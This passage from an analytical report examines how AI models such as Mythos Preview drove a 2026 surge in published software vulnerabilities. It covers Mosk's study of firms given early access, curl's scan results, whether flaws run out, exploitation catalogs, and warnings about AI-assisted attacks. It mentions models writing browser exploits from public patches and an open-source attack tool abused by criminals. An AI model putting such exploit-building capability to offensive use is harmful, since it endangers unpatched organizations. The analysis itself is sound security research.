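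Since September 2021, Chinese law has required software makers to report flaws to the industry ministry within two days. It also bars researchers from publishing details before a fix exists and restricts what they can share with foreign organizations. If the authorities had quietly tightened these rules in April 2026, Chinese firms would have published fewer flaws and Mosk would have overestimated the effect of access.

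Mosk points out that a constant difference in rules wouldn't bias the results, since the method compares changes. There are also no signs of a new restriction. After the launch, the number of vulnerabilities that Chinese makers published themselves rose from 46 to 62 per month. Researchers can also get a number for a flaw from an independent issuer without the maker's cooperation. A crackdown should have pushed more flaws onto that route, but its share fell from 63% to 61%. More independent researchers received credit for flaws in Chinese products than before. This answer is fairly convincing, though Mosk acknowledges that no public data could reveal flaws that the authorities kept out of every database.

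The Chinese count has another peculiarity. An independent issuer called VulDB issues 44% of the Chinese firms' CVE records, mostly for outside researchers, and its output for Chinese products fell from 172 in April to 85, 34 and 18 in the next three months. That made Chinese growth look weaker just after the launch. The published counts allow a rough check of how much this matters. Suppose VulDB had stayed at 172 in each of those months:

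87 + 138 + 154 = 379 more records, or about 63 a month over six months

(192.7 + 63) ÷ 157.2 = 1.63 times the earlier Chinese total

3.96 ÷ 1.63 ≈ 2.4

The firms with access would still have more than doubled their output relative to the Chinese firms, even on this generous assumption.

The two groups also make rather different products. Two router makers, Tenda and TOTOLINK, account for 43% of the Chinese vulnerabilities in the main comparison. Mosk replies that both groups sell operating systems, phones and network equipment, much of it written in languages prone to memory errors. Memory errors made up 41% of the Chinese firms' vulnerabilities before the launch and 33% of the other group's. But having similar types of vulnerabilities doesn't guarantee that the two groups' counts would otherwise have grown at the same rate, especially once people everywhere had better tools for searching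 the most popular American software.

### The comparison with 26 other large firms

Mosk therefore also compared the Glasswing partners with 26 large non-Chinese firms, including Oracle, Adobe, Intel and five banks. These firms are closer to the partners in size and could use the same public models. The comparison ends in May because some of them may have joined the project when Anthropic expanded it on June 2. The estimated effect of access is only about 40%, and it isn't significant at the usual 5% level by one of Mosk's two tests.

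The shorter period explains much of the drop. Relative to the Chinese firms, the partners were only 27% and 68% above their February level in the first two months of access, and most of the later months were higher. The two comparisons therefore give roughly similar results for the spring, but the evidence for a larger effect in the summer comes only from the comparison with Chinese firms.

The 40% may also be too low, because some of the 26 firms already had the model. Oracle told its database customers that updates starting in April 2026 fix vulnerabilities found with Mythos Preview and OpenAI's restricted models. Oracle's monthly average rose from 28 vulnerabilities before the launch to 67 in April and May. Mosk's comparison counts this increase as growth without access and subtracts it from the effect.

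Bloomberg Law's *Wall Street Banks Try Out Anthropic's Mythos as US Urges* (2026) reported on April 10 that Goldman Sachs, Citigroup, Bank of America and Morgan Stanley were testing Mythos. All four are in the comparison group of 26 firms supposedly without access. So is Cloudflare, which says it received an invitation some weeks before mid-May. At least six of the 26 firms had access during the period. Mosk notes that Anthropic gave more than 40 unnamed organizations access at the launch, but still treats the 26 firms as not yet having it.

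Of the six companies, only Oracle could have changed the result much. The four banks published no vulnerabilities during the study, and Cloudflare published none in April or May. Cloudflare had found 2,000 bugs by then, but they were mostly in its own systems, and a count of CVE records can miss many bugs in software that a company doesn't distribute.

### Fixing did not visibly slow down

If new findings had overwhelmed engineers at the firms with early access, they should have taken longer to fix flaws that other people reported. Mosk checked this with 658 flaws that the Zero Day Initiative had reported to vendors from October 2025 to June 2026. The firms with access did not slow down relative to other vendors. The estimate leans toward faster fixing and rules out a slowdown of more than about 13%.

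Linux distributions, whose security teams did not have the model, also kept up, shipping fixes for flaws in the partners' software in a median of one day both before and after the launch. The data rule out a fall of more than about 11 percentage points in the share of flaws fixed within 90 days.

Like the Zero Day Initiative's yearly medians, both tests leave out flaws that vendors have not yet fixed and published, and there could be many of these. In May, Anthropic reported more than ten thousand serious flaws from about 50 partners in a month, while Mosk estimates 470 additional published vulnerabilities a month at 13 firms. The groups differ, but the gap is big enough that fixing may well have become a bottleneck for flaws outside the data. Mosk draws the same conclusion and treats the publication estimates as a lower bound on the effect on discovery.

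### Outside researchers moved to other code

Many people earn bug bounties by finding flaws in other companies' software. Mosk followed 7,237 outside researchers and teams who were credited with at least one vulnerability in 2024, and measured how much of their work that year was on the Glasswing firms' code. If the firms now found their own flaws with Mythos Preview, people who specialized in that code would face more competition.

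Researchers who had worked only on the code of firms with early access in 2024 reported 57% fewer flaws in that code after the model's launch, compared with researchers who had not worked on it. They also reported about 2.4 times as many flaws in the code of other non-Chinese firms. Their chance of being credited with any vulnerability in a given month did not change, so Mosk concludes that they moved to other code instead of leaving the field.

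The 57% decline is small in absolute terms. For the 981 researchers who had done most of their work on Glasswing code, it amounts to about one fewer vulnerability per researcher every two years. Some of the decline may have started earlier. Researchers who had an unusually productive 2024 would tend to find fewer vulnerabilities afterwards in any case, and Mosk found a downward drift during 2025.

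The figure is also relative. Outsiders' monthly reports on these firms' products tripled overall, largely because of people who had received no credit in 2024. This does not fit well with Mosk's explanation, because if the firms' own searches had made their code much less rewarding, the newcomers should have stayed away too. Perhaps public AI tools brought in so many new finders that the established ones lost out to them as well as to the firms' own teams.

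If some researchers moved to Chinese products because of Glasswing, they raised the number of vulnerabilities found in the comparison group. That would make Mosk's main estimate slightly too low.

### No sign of more attacks on the new flaws

Because attackers read CVE records, a company that publishes twice as many vulnerabilities might suffer more attacks. Before the launch, 1.4% of the vulnerabilities at the firms with access had evidence of exploitation within a month of publication. After the launch, this share fell by 0.9 percentage points, or about two thirds, relative to the Chinese firms. Over three months, the decline was smaller and not statistically significant.

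Evidence of attacks on Chinese products came to light a median of 175 days after a vulnerability was published, compared with zero days for the Glasswing firms. Only eight Chinese vulnerabilities in the main period were known to have been exploited within three months. Mosk therefore relied more on the 26 other large firms to study exploitation. In that comparison, the share of vulnerabilities exploited within three months fell by 1.2 percentage points from 1.9%, but the number exploited did not change significantly.

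A lower share with an unchanged number mostly reflects a larger denominator. The firms with access had about 6.5 vulnerabilities a month that attackers exploited within three months, both before and after the launch, while their published total rose by two thirds or more:

1 ÷ 1.67 ≈ 0.60

This alone would cut the share by 40%, even if no attack were prevented. The estimated fall is two thirds, but its margin of error easily includes 40%. Most of the decline comes from flaws already under attack when published, and this too is almost automatic. Vendors often learn of such flaws because someone detects an attack, whereas flaws found by scanning the code usually have no known attacks.

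Mosk calls the decline only suggestive. The results don't show that Mythos Preview found flaws just before attackers would have. If it had, zero-day attacks should eventually become less common, but so far they haven't. Before the launch, attackers had probably already developed most of the zero-days they used that summer, so six months may be too short to see a change.

The finding of no additional attacks is also less certain than it sounds. Mosk writes that the data rule out a doubling. That holds for all vulnerabilities exploited within three months, where the 95% interval ends at an increase of about 40%. But if publishing vulnerabilities helped attackers, the increase would be in those first exploited after publication, and for these the interval extends to nearly three times the earlier number. Exploit code increased by about two thirds, roughly in line with the number of published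 vulnerabilities. This comparison covers only vulnerabilities published through May, before the largest increases.

### What the estimate measures

The 120% figure comes from comparing firms that had Mythos Preview with firms that had other AI tools. Chinese companies could use domestic models such as DeepSeek V4 and GLM-5.2. On one US government test of exploit building, GLM-5.2 scored 21.4, compared with 57.2 for Mythos Preview and about 40 for the best public American models. Mosk argues that this is the right comparison for learning what a frontier model adds. The comparison would understate the effect of AI as a whole, because the growth that Mosk subtracts includes the effect of Chinese firms' own use of AI. It could also overstate what Mythos Preview added for an American firm that already had Opus and GPT-5.5.

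The design can't separate the model's effect from the effects of other changes at the same firms. Anthropic's partners also got free credits. According to Anthropic, they used shared instructions for the model and a scaffold built for this work, exchanged best practices, and brought in outside firms to check results. Their managers presumably assigned more staff to security as well. All of this began at about the same time, so the comparison attributes the combined effect to access. Mosk's study therefore doesn't weaken Epoch AI's argument that earlier models might have found the same flaws with enough spending.

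The study provides even less evidence about neglected code. CVE records don't show when someone last searched a piece of software, and for closed-source products Mosk could not observe when a flaw entered the code. The number of affected versions is a rough substitute. Reports of flaws present in many versions rose by an estimated 79%, so access did lead to the discovery of more long-lived flaws, but these reports did not increase faster than reports of other flaws. Mosk's finding that the firms weren't releasing old reports concerns flaws they already knew about. That test would count a flaw as new if it went unnoticed for twenty years and was published three weeks after its discovery.

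## How much of the surge comes from long-neglected code

A flaw can go unnoticed for twenty years because it is hard to find or because few people looked. The difference matters for forecasts, because discoveries in neglected code should decline once people have searched it.

On one view, the surge comes as much from decades of weak investment in security as from AI. Ollie Whitehouse of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, quoted in Computer Weekly, wrote that skilled people can now use AI to exploit the industry's "technical debt", the problems that build up when companies put off work on their software. The centre expects a "forced correction" in all software, commercial and open-source.

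Niels Provos, who has run security at Google and Stripe, also blames priorities. Provos (2026) writes in *The day after the zero-days* that most corporate security chiefs know that patching one flaw after another isn't enough, but lack the budget, executive support and engineers to do more. Resilient Cyber's *You Don't Need a Frontier Model to Find Zero Days*, which introduces an interview with Provos, describes his argument as more about incentives than technology. This is evidence of weak investment in defense generally, but it doesn't show that nobody had searched the particular code where AI found flaws.

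The usual reply is that some of these flaws were in code that experts had audited and fuzzers had tested for years. Provos introduced one of them in November 1998, when he added a feature to OpenBSD that compared two numbers incorrectly. An attacker could use the mistake to crash the system. He had reviewed the code himself, and OpenBSD's developers are known for careful auditing, but the mistake remained for 27 years until Mythos Preview found it. Provos calls this a useful data point about what careful human review will and will not catch.

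Published work offers only indirect evidence of neglect, and there is no agreed way to measure how much of the surge comes from neglected code and how much from better tools. Every discovery requires both a flaw that earlier searches missed and a tool that can find it.

Nobody knows how large the security backlog is either. This backlog consists of old flaws left in software because little effort went into finding or fixing them. Alex Gaynor, a security engineer at Anthropic, calls the number of flaws in a codebase one of the hardest things to estimate. One can count the known flaws that still need a patch, and perhaps estimate the unknown ones from how long past flaws took to surface. But Gaynor points out in *You can't bug fix your way out of the vulnpocalypse* that people tend to assume the rate of discovery will stay the same, and that a new tool can suddenly change it.

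A similar surge came when developers built fuzzers that favor inputs reaching new parts of a program. Gaynor recalls that almost any code that read structured data was then sure to yield a fair number of vulnerabilities. Those flaws already existed, even in code whose developers had followed the best practice of the time. Some of the backlog was also already known, since maintainers fixed only about a quarter of syzbot's reports within 90 days even before language models could find flaws.

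### How old the flaws are

The most direct sign of a backlog is the age of the flaws. Lbath and colleagues measured each flaw's age from the release that introduced it to the fix. From July to October 2026, the monthly number of reported flaws that were at least ten years old and rated high or critical was 6 to 11 times that of 2025. The range covers the Linux kernel, Windows, open-source packages and other software with dated releases.

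Most of that increase simply followed the overall rise in CVE records. The published counts give a rough idea of how much:

16,949 records in October 2026 ÷ 3,964 in an average month of January–October 2025 ≈ 4.3

4.3 × (56% rated high or critical ÷ 46%) ≈ 5.2

By October, serious flaws of any age were appearing about five times as often as in 2025, and the old ones had increased somewhat faster. Among records with a known age, the share at least ten years old rose by 6 to 9 percentage points. That shift is real but much smaller than "6 to 11 times" suggests.

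The sample is also narrow, because the researchers could date most of the kernel's records but only 2 to 3% of the others. Outside the kernel, the dated records may come disproportionately from projects like curl, whose maintainers work out when each mistake entered the code. Such projects are probably better run than most, so the figures may not be representative of the most neglected software.

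Even complete data on the age of vulnerabilities wouldn't show how much of the surge comes from neglected code. Researchers had found before the surge that vulnerabilities in open-source code can last for years. Age alone doesn't distinguish an old flaw in a forgotten library from one in code that dozens of experts have read. That requires knowing who had searched the code before.

### Code that people had already searched

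Curl has an unusually good public record of such searches. Before Mythos Preview scanned it, developers had checked the code with several AI tools for eight to ten months, in addition to years of fuzzing and human audits. The results below come from Daniel Stenberg's posts.

| Date | Search | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-2025 to May 2026 | AISLE, Zeropath and OpenAI's Codex Security | 200 to 300 bug fixes, with probably a dozen or more CVE records |
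| May 2026 | First Mythos Preview scan | One low-severity vulnerability and about 20 bugs |
| September 2026 | Anthropic's OSS Scanner | One high-severity vulnerability |
| November 2026 | Anthropic's OSS Scanner | Five low-severity vulnerabilities and 36 ordinary bugs |

The May scan listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities, of which curl's security team accepted one. In *curl up 2026 summary*, Stenberg (2026) concluded that the hype around the model was mostly marketing and saw no evidence that it found more advanced problems than earlier tools. He also acknowledged that the earlier tools had many more bugs to find, and easier ones. The scan is therefore a poor test of the model, because a tool that runs last will find fewer bugs even if it is better.

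Epoch AI read the same result as a sign that earlier AI tools had already found every flaw in curl that Mythos Preview could have found. This may be true of that one scan, but curl still had many flaws. By late May, the project had confirmed 12 vulnerabilities to announce with its next release, only one of them from that scan. By November, it had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities in 2026, according to *curl on OSS-Scanner* and Stenberg's other autumn posts. The project had published 188 CVE records in its entire history up to May.

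During uploads over HTTP/2, a common protocol for web traffic, the September flaw could make curl keep using memory it had already released. The report on the May scan listed the HTTP/2 code among the parts covered and said the scan had found no memory errors anywhere. Unless the flaw was added after May, the scan missed one of the worst flaws in curl in years.

By contrast, Mythos Preview found serious old flaws in OpenBSD and FreeBSD, and even AISLE's cheap scan of FreeBSD turned up a suspected bug about 26 years old. People had examined these systems for decades too. If AI tools had not yet searched them as thoroughly as curl, that would explain much of the difference. Code that human auditors and fuzzers have searched well can still be nearly untouched by AI. Stenberg expects any project that hasn't yet used AI tools to find a huge number of flaws once it does, with Mythos Preview or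 many of its rivals.

The comparison is rough, though. Someone with access to Mythos Preview scanned about 178,000 lines of curl's code and sent Stenberg the report, while Anthropic made about a thousand runs on OpenBSD, a whole operating system. Nobody has published what the curl scan cost, so we can't compare the number of flaws found per dollar.

Provos used his open-source scaffold, IronCurtain, to find the OpenBSD flaw again with Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the open-weight model GLM 5.1. He puts the cost of an audit at tens to low hundreds of dollars. He already knew about the flaw, which made this easier than discovering it, but the result suggests that finding it did not require Mythos Preview. The result doesn't weaken the claim that AI has improved on human review, because human reviewers had missed the flaw since 1998.

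Curl also shows that a project can be carefully scrutinized without being well funded. Stenberg, who works at least 50 hours a week on curl, attributes its reputation to decades of relentless work. No company owns the project or pays for a large security team. Stenberg writes that he is jealous of projects that shipped a disastrous bug, because some of them then got the money to hire several full-time engineers.

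The most neglected software may hardly appear in the surge. In their April 2026 essay *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, Schneier and David Lie argued that language models do best on the kind of code they saw in training, such as popular open-source projects and major browsers, and would probably do worst on industrial control systems, medical devices and the software of regional banks. The essay did not test this prediction. But Anthropic also gave early access mainly to the makers of widely used software, so the number of flaws found reflects that software more than the rest.

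### Whether searching uses up the flaws

People who expect the surge to end soon assume that searching a program eventually uses up its supply of flaws. Security researchers debated this long before language models. In *Is finding security holes a good idea?* (2005), Eric Rescorla found no clear sign of depletion in mature software, according to Lbath and colleagues. If the supply hardly shrinks, fixing one flaw does little to stop an attacker from finding another, and announcing the flaw puts everyone who hasn't installed the fix at risk.

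A year later, in *Milk or wine*, Andy Ozment and Stuart Schechter asked whether software security improves with age. They studied OpenBSD and did see vulnerabilities decline after years of audits. Both results could be right, since OpenBSD's developers audited their code more persistently than most.

But the flaw that Provos had added in 1998 was still in OpenBSD's code when the paper was published. The decline showed that people were finding fewer flaws with the methods they had, but not how many a different method would find. Likewise, a future fall in AI discoveries might mean that the code is nearly clean, or only that the current models have found what they can.

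In 2014, Schneier asked whether vulnerabilities are "sparse" or "plentiful". Fixing five flaws makes an attacker's job much harder if a program has ten, but it changes almost nothing if the program has ten thousand.

The number of flaws also depends on how quickly developers add new ones. *Approaching zero bugs?*, an April 2026 post by Stenberg, starts from the point that each fix leaves fewer bugs in the code. Lbath and colleagues cite it, along with Gaynor's essay, for the argument that fixing bugs one by one does not converge. Curl's developers made over 300 changes to the code in just over three weeks in the fall, about 200 of them bug fixes. Each change could introduce a new mistake, and some fixes leave part of the old one in place. AI could therefore keep finding flaws in an active project even after the project had cleared its backlog.

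### When several people find the same flaw

Rediscovery offers some evidence about whether flaws are sparse. If a program has only a few, people who search it independently should often find the same ones. In 2017, the research organization RAND estimated that other people rediscover about 5.7% of privately held zero-days each year. This low rate suggests that flaws were plentiful at the time relative to the effort people spent finding them.

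That rate also makes very old flaws less surprising. If it applied to every flaw and never changed, the share that nobody had rediscovered after 27 years would be:

(1 − 0.057)²⁷ ≈ 0.21

About one flaw in five would last as long as the one in OpenBSD. This figure is only an illustration, because RAND studied zero-days that skilled people had already found, and the rate surely varies between programs. But it shows that long survival alone is weak evidence that a flaw was exceptionally hard to find, since a program with many flaws will have some very old ones by chance.

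In 2026 there were signs that rediscovery had become much more common. In October, three parties reported the same flaw in PHP, a programming language used on many websites, within six weeks. Garrity counted 18 of Anthropic's findings that already had a patch when Anthropic reported them. Linux maintainers now ask people to treat any bug found with a language model as public knowledge, according to Lbath and colleagues. Anthropic sent curl 45 findings in November, and Stenberg thought someone else would probably have reported them if Anthropic hadn't.

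Open-source maintainers used to owe the finder of a flaw a quick response because the finder offered a rare insight and kept it secret until there was a fix. Valsorda (2026), who maintains open-source cryptography software, argues that these premises are no longer true. That claim is too general, since the report of the September flaw in curl provided a valuable insight that the project's many other reporters had not offered. The argument is more convincing for minor flaws that anyone can find by running a popular tool.

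None of these cases gives a new rate to compare with RAND's 5.7%. Garrity's 18 cases include only findings whose details Anthropic had made public, and people notice collisions more than the many flaws that only one person reports. The finders are also less independent than they used to be. According to Stenberg, as soon as the curl project announces a set of vulnerabilities, many researchers have their AI tools look for similar mistakes in nearby code. Two of them may then report the same flaw because both started from the same announcement.

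Frequent overlap doesn't prove that few flaws remain, either. In Galea Curmi and Wilde's experiment, about two thirds of the flaws that GLM-5.3 found in one run turned up again in the other, yet the two runs together missed more than 100 flaws that other models found. Many people using the same few models would also keep finding the same flaws and missing others.

### What the records show up to October 2026

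If flaws are sparse, the number of records should peak and then fall, starting with the code that people have searched most. Serious old flaws should also become rarer. If flaws are plentiful, the number could stay high for as long as people pay for searches and have the staff to handle the results.

So far, the records look more like the second case. The number of new CVE records was still rising in October 2026, and Lbath and colleagues found no sign that flaws were running out in the code they could date. AI tools have searched curl several times, and its maintainers said in October that they saw no end to the reports. But most of the flaws in curl are minor. The one from September was the first the project had rated high since October 2023, so the supply of serious flaws in curl may be much smaller than one would guess from the total.

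It is too early to reject the sparse view. Publication lags behind discovery, so CVE records could keep rising for months after AI systems begin to find fewer flaws. Anthropic alone has tens of thousands of candidates that nobody outside the company has reviewed. New models and new users also joined the search throughout the year. If each new model can find flaws that the previous one missed, the total can rise even while any one model has fewer left to find. A fairer test would be to search the same code repeatedly with the same model and budget, and track how many new flaws each search finds.

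Lbath and colleagues also described a scenario in which the surge passes. In it, the number of records credited to AI peaks when three practitioners expect it to, then halves every 10 to 24 months, a range based partly on how discoveries developed after fuzzing and audits were introduced. The scenario assumes a peak, so it isn't evidence that one is coming. But it shows that even if the optimists are right about the peak, the number of new vulnerabilities could stay well above its old level for years.

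### What sustained investment achieved

If weak investment partly caused the backlog, software that received more investment should have fewer flaws. The best evidence for this comes from Android. Google has increasingly written new Android code in memory-safe languages such as Rust, which prevent most of the mistakes that let a program read or overwrite the wrong part of memory. Memory errors fell from 76% of Android platform vulnerabilities in 2019 to below 20% by 2025. Lbath and colleagues assessed 15 defenses and rated the evidence as strong only for memory-safe languages.

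A share can fall because other kinds of flaws become more common, but that is unlikely to explain most of this change:

2019: 76 memory errors ÷ 24 other flaws ≈ 3.2

2025: 20 memory errors ÷ 80 other flaws = 0.25

Memory errors became at least 92% less common relative to other flaws. If the number of memory errors had stayed the same, other flaws would have had to grow nearly thirteenfold to produce that drop. The change took six years and began well before AI systems could find vulnerabilities in real software. Google had the means to prevent a large class of flaws, and so did the companies that put off the same work.

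The evidence mainly concerns new code. It doesn't show how to remove the mistakes already in old C and C++ programs, where many of the decade-old flaws of 2026 turned up. Lbath and colleagues report that language models have so far translated C programs of at most a few thousand lines into safe Rust. (In the fall, two groups used AI to rewrite all of curl in Rust, one of them for a claimed $8,600. Stenberg points out that these versions lack the 200 or so bug fixes that curl received in the meantime.)

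The benefit of memory-safe languages also depends on the software. Stenberg estimates that one would probably have prevented only 14 of the 81 vulnerabilities confirmed in curl in 2026, or 17%. One reason may be that curl's developers had already worked to make its C code safer. The Mythos Preview report attributed the lack of memory errors to protections built into the code, such as strict limits on the size of data and numbers. However, the September flaw, curl's worst of the year, was a memory error, so a memory-safe language might have prevented it.

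Companies can sometimes remove a whole class of flaws without changing programming languages. Gaynor describes an old program of a few hundred thousand lines in which every database command was vulnerable because the code pasted users' text directly into it. The team fixed the commands together rather than reviewing them one by one. It wrote a single function that handled such text safely, moved every command to it and added an automatic check that rejected any other method. This removed thousands of vulnerabilities in a week or two and kept them from coming back.

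Gaynor thinks similar measures could address six of the ten most common causes of the flaws known to have been used in attacks in 2025, including the top three. That supports the view that many flaws persist because companies didn't make well-understood improvements. But attackers chose which of those flaws to use, and the flaws AI found in 2026 may have a different mix of causes.

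## Whether more discoveries have led to more attacks

In 2026, attackers had more than twice as many newly published flaws to choose from as in 2025. Public catalogs of exploited flaws do not show that attackers used many more flaws, or used them much sooner, in the first half of the year. In the fall, British and American agencies reported a rise in attacks by people using AI tools. Both can be true because the catalogs count exploited flaws rather than attacks.

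### How an attack gets into a catalog

CISA lists a flaw only after somebody has noticed and confirmed an attack, which can take a long time. Lbath and colleagues cite a 2012 study in which zero-day attacks went on for an average of 312 days before the flaw became public. The date in a catalog is therefore the date when people learned of an attack, which may be long after it began.

The catalogs also differ greatly in size. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) counts 495 flaws with first evidence of exploitation in the first half of the year. Flashpoint's *Global Threat Intelligence Report* gives 239 for the same months and puts CISA's number at 82. VulnCheck also runs real, vulnerable machines to see what attackers try. It saw attacks on those machines using 61 of its 495 flaws, and CISA had listed only 12 of those 61.

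The count of exploited flaws depends on who reports them. Of the 495 exploited flaws in VulnCheck's data, CISA was the first to report only 19, and Patchstack, a firm that specializes in the website software WordPress, was first for 70. In all, 79 sources were first to report at least one. The count rose sharply in 2024, at about the time Patchstack and two similar firms began assigning many more CVE numbers to WordPress plugins. Better reporting can produce such a jump even if attackers' behavior stays the same.

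A catalog also lists each flaw once, whether attackers used it against one organization or a hundred thousand, so new attacks on a flaw already listed don't increase the total.

### What the catalogs show up to mid-2026

Lbath and colleagues measured the delay between the publication of a flaw's CVE record and its listing by CISA. Among flaws that CISA listed within 90 days, the median delay was 2 to 5 days in every year from 2022 to 2026. Each year, CISA listed 24 to 30% of these flaws on or before the day the record was published, with no trend over the years. The 90-day limit makes the years comparable, since attackers have had much longer to exploit older flaws, but it excludes attacks that were discovered later. The 2026 figures cover only records published up to mid-July.

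Public exploit code did not appear sooner either. In 2026, the median delay between a vulnerability's record and public exploit code was 5 days, compared with 1 to 2 days from 2020 to 2025. This is only mildly reassuring, because an attacker who can get a model to write an exploit has less need for public code and no reason to publish any.

VulnCheck's catalog seems to show attackers speeding up. The median time from CVE record to first evidence of exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 in the first half of 2026. The full distribution makes this look less dramatic:

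| First evidence of exploitation | 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| On or before the day of the record | 256 (29%) | 116 (23%) |
| 1 to 31 days after | 80 (9%) | 75 (15%) |
| 32 to 365 days after | 228 (26%) | 156 (32%) |
| More than a year after | 320 (36%) | 148 (30%) |
| Total | 884 | 495 |

The share with evidence within the first month barely changed, from 38% in 2025 to 39% in 2026. The median fell largely because flaws more than a year old made up less of the total. That could happen even if attackers were no faster, because the surge in new records gave them many more recent flaws to choose from.

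The second row is more worrying because VulnCheck recorded nearly as many flaws first exploited 1 to 31 days after publication in half of 2026 as in all of 2025, so the rate almost doubled. I would expect this if attackers were learning from newly published records and patches. In its summary, VulnCheck combines this row with the one above, where the rate fell slightly, and describes early exploitation as steady at roughly 200 flaws. I would not rely much on a single half-year, though, especially since the number of published vulnerabilities had also grown by almost half.

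The number of exploited flaws overall grew far more slowly than the number of published ones. VulnCheck counted 10% more exploited flaws than in the previous six months, while the number of CVE records grew by 45%. Newly exploited flaws equaled 2.7% of new records in late 2023 and 1.4% in the first half of 2026. The gap may narrow later, because evidence of an attack often surfaces months or years after a flaw is published.

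Attackers were no more likely to use AI-found flaws than others. VulnCheck's July figure of about 1% covers 1,061 flaws credited to AI-assisted discovery. Attackers had used 14 of them, close to the 15 expected at the general rate of 1.4%. The 14 include flaws in Windows, the Linux kernel and the publishing software Ghost. But this comparison covers only flaws that finders reported and credited to AI, so it leaves out any that attackers found with AI and kept to themselves.

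### Why Mandiant's numbers look so different

Mandiant, a Google company that investigates break-ins, reports that the mean time to exploit fell from 63 days in 2018 and 2019 to 5 days in 2023. Google Cloud's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) gives an estimate of −7 days for 2025, which means that exploitation began, on average, a week before the patch came out.

The three measures start and stop at different events and cover different flaws:

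| Source | From | To | Flaws covered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lbath and colleagues, using CISA's catalog | CVE record | CISA listing | Listed within 90 days | Median of 2 to 5 days, 2022–2026 |
| VulnCheck | CVE record | First evidence of exploitation | All newly exploited flaws, however old | Median of 120 days in 2025, 80 in early 2026 |
| Mandiant | Patch | First observed attack | Exploited flaws that Mandiant tracks | Mean of 63 days in 2018–2019, −7 in 2025 |

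For the Linux flaw Copy Fail, the delay before CISA's listing was 9 days from the CVE record but 30 days from the patch.

Mandiant also uses a mean, which a few extreme cases can shift much more than they would a median. One attack that began 312 days before a patch would cancel out about 62 attacks that each began 5 days after one (312 ÷ 5 ≈ 62). The −7 therefore doesn't mean that attacks on a typical flaw begin a week before its patch.

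Patches can still help when the time to exploit is negative. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* describes a 2025 flaw in Microsoft's SharePoint that at least two groups exploited as a zero-day. Three more groups exploited it after Microsoft had released patches, and a prompt update could have stopped them. Time to exploit depends only on the first attack, so it doesn't reflect the later ones.

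AI discovery can't explain most of Mandiant's trend, because the drop from 63 days to 5 came before language models were finding vulnerabilities in real software. The negative figure for 2025 probably reflects more zero-day attacks that year. Consistent with this, VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 2026* (2026) reports that the share of exploited flaws with evidence of an attack by the day of the CVE record rose from 23.6% in 2024 to 29% in 2025. The share fell back to 23% in the first half of 2026, just as AI discovery began to increase rapidly.

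### The warnings of fall 2026

On November 3, Richard Horne, head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, warned of a possible "unprecedented rise" in cyber incidents in the coming months. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that officials could see companies were finding many more flaws, but experts had not yet observed a matching rise in exploitation.

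Three weeks later, the agency said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reports that the attackers combine automated hacking tools with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. The agency singled out a tool called Artex. It said the attacks had become faster, cheaper and more persistent, but that none of the weaknesses being exploited were new and the tools gave a typical attacker no new abilities.

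On December 5, the FBI warned of AI-enabled campaigns since at least October against government, law enforcement and other critical sectors around the world. Earlier that week, CISA said it had responded to "numerous" attacks involving automated AI tools (Skinner, 2026, *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*). It is unclear from summaries of the FBI's notice whether the attackers used new flaws. Monitum OT's *FBI warns attackers use autonomous AI against infrastructure and government* (2026) notes that the news report it relies on doesn't name affected products or versions. According to ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026), the notice doesn't name victims or give the number of incidents, and people still choose the targets and supervise the tools.

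Artex's developers released it in July as an open-source tool for testing an organization's defenses, and attackers were abusing it within weeks. It disappeared from GitHub on October 8 but kept spreading. A search of internet scans up to November 24 found 8,427 exposed Artex control panels, 7,596 of which first appeared after the removal. Some of the panels belong to researchers and legitimate testers, so this is not a count of attackers.

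The British evidence, which is the more specific, therefore concerns known weaknesses. It suggests that AI is increasing the number of attacks, but not that AI discoveries are behind the increase. The catalogs could miss most of such an increase, because attackers may be using flaws already listed, or weaknesses such as poor passwords that never get a CVE record. Attackers have targeted a new flaw at least once recently. In October, someone tried to exploit the PHP flaw that three parties had reported before its agreed publication date. Lbath and colleagues don't say whether AI played any part in those attempts.

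### Patches that nobody has installed

Attackers can do a lot with known flaws because many organizations leave them unpatched. Verizon found that organizations had fully fixed only 26% of known exploited vulnerabilities in 2025, according to Lbath and colleagues. These flaws have the strongest case for urgent fixing, and the figure predates the 2026 surge. In *Preparing for a ‘vulnerability patch wave’* (May 2026), NCSC urged organizations to get ready for many more patches. If their staff can install only a limited number each month, the share of these flaws they fully fix could fall further.

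A patch also gives attackers information, because they can compare the old and new code to see what changed. Mythos Preview wrote exploits for browser engines within hours, starting from public patches. The open-weight model GLM-5.3 developed attacks on six Firefox releases using only what was public when each came out. These demonstrations don't show that attackers are doing this routinely. But a company that takes weeks to update would be exposed for nearly all of that time to anyone who could develop exploits this quickly.

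Automatic updates shorten this period. In research that Lbath and colleagues cite, manual updates took 41 days to patch half of the vulnerable machines and silent updates took 27 days, which is still far longer than a few hours.

### Whether AI can repair as well as it attacks

AI could help defenders catch up by writing patches, but many of its patches fail. In *Half of the AI patches don't work with Keith Hoodlet*, Bressers (2026) interviews a co-author of a study by the password-manager company 1Password. The researchers chose six very serious flaws, with an average severity score above 9, that had been public for less than two months, so models were unlikely to have seen the fixes in training.

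Six difficult flaws are too few to give a general failure rate, and some working systems have done much better than "half". Very few of the fixes from OpenAI's Defense Factory were later undone, and maintainers accepted every Linux kernel patch that one research agent submitted. That agent was adapting existing fixes to older versions of Linux, which is easier than devising a new one. People or automated tests had also usually filtered these patches before anyone counted them, so a model's first attempt may be far less reliable than the patches that were counted.

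An October 2026 experiment in *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (Heldt, Turk and colleagues, 2026) directly compared how well AI agents exploit and repair software flaws. The agents worked in five software environments whose flaws had no public description or fix. Four involved real flaws the researchers had investigated, some still unpatched, and the fifth was built for the test. Agents had three hours to write either an exploit or a repair, which a program graded from 0 to 1. A repair also had to keep the software working.

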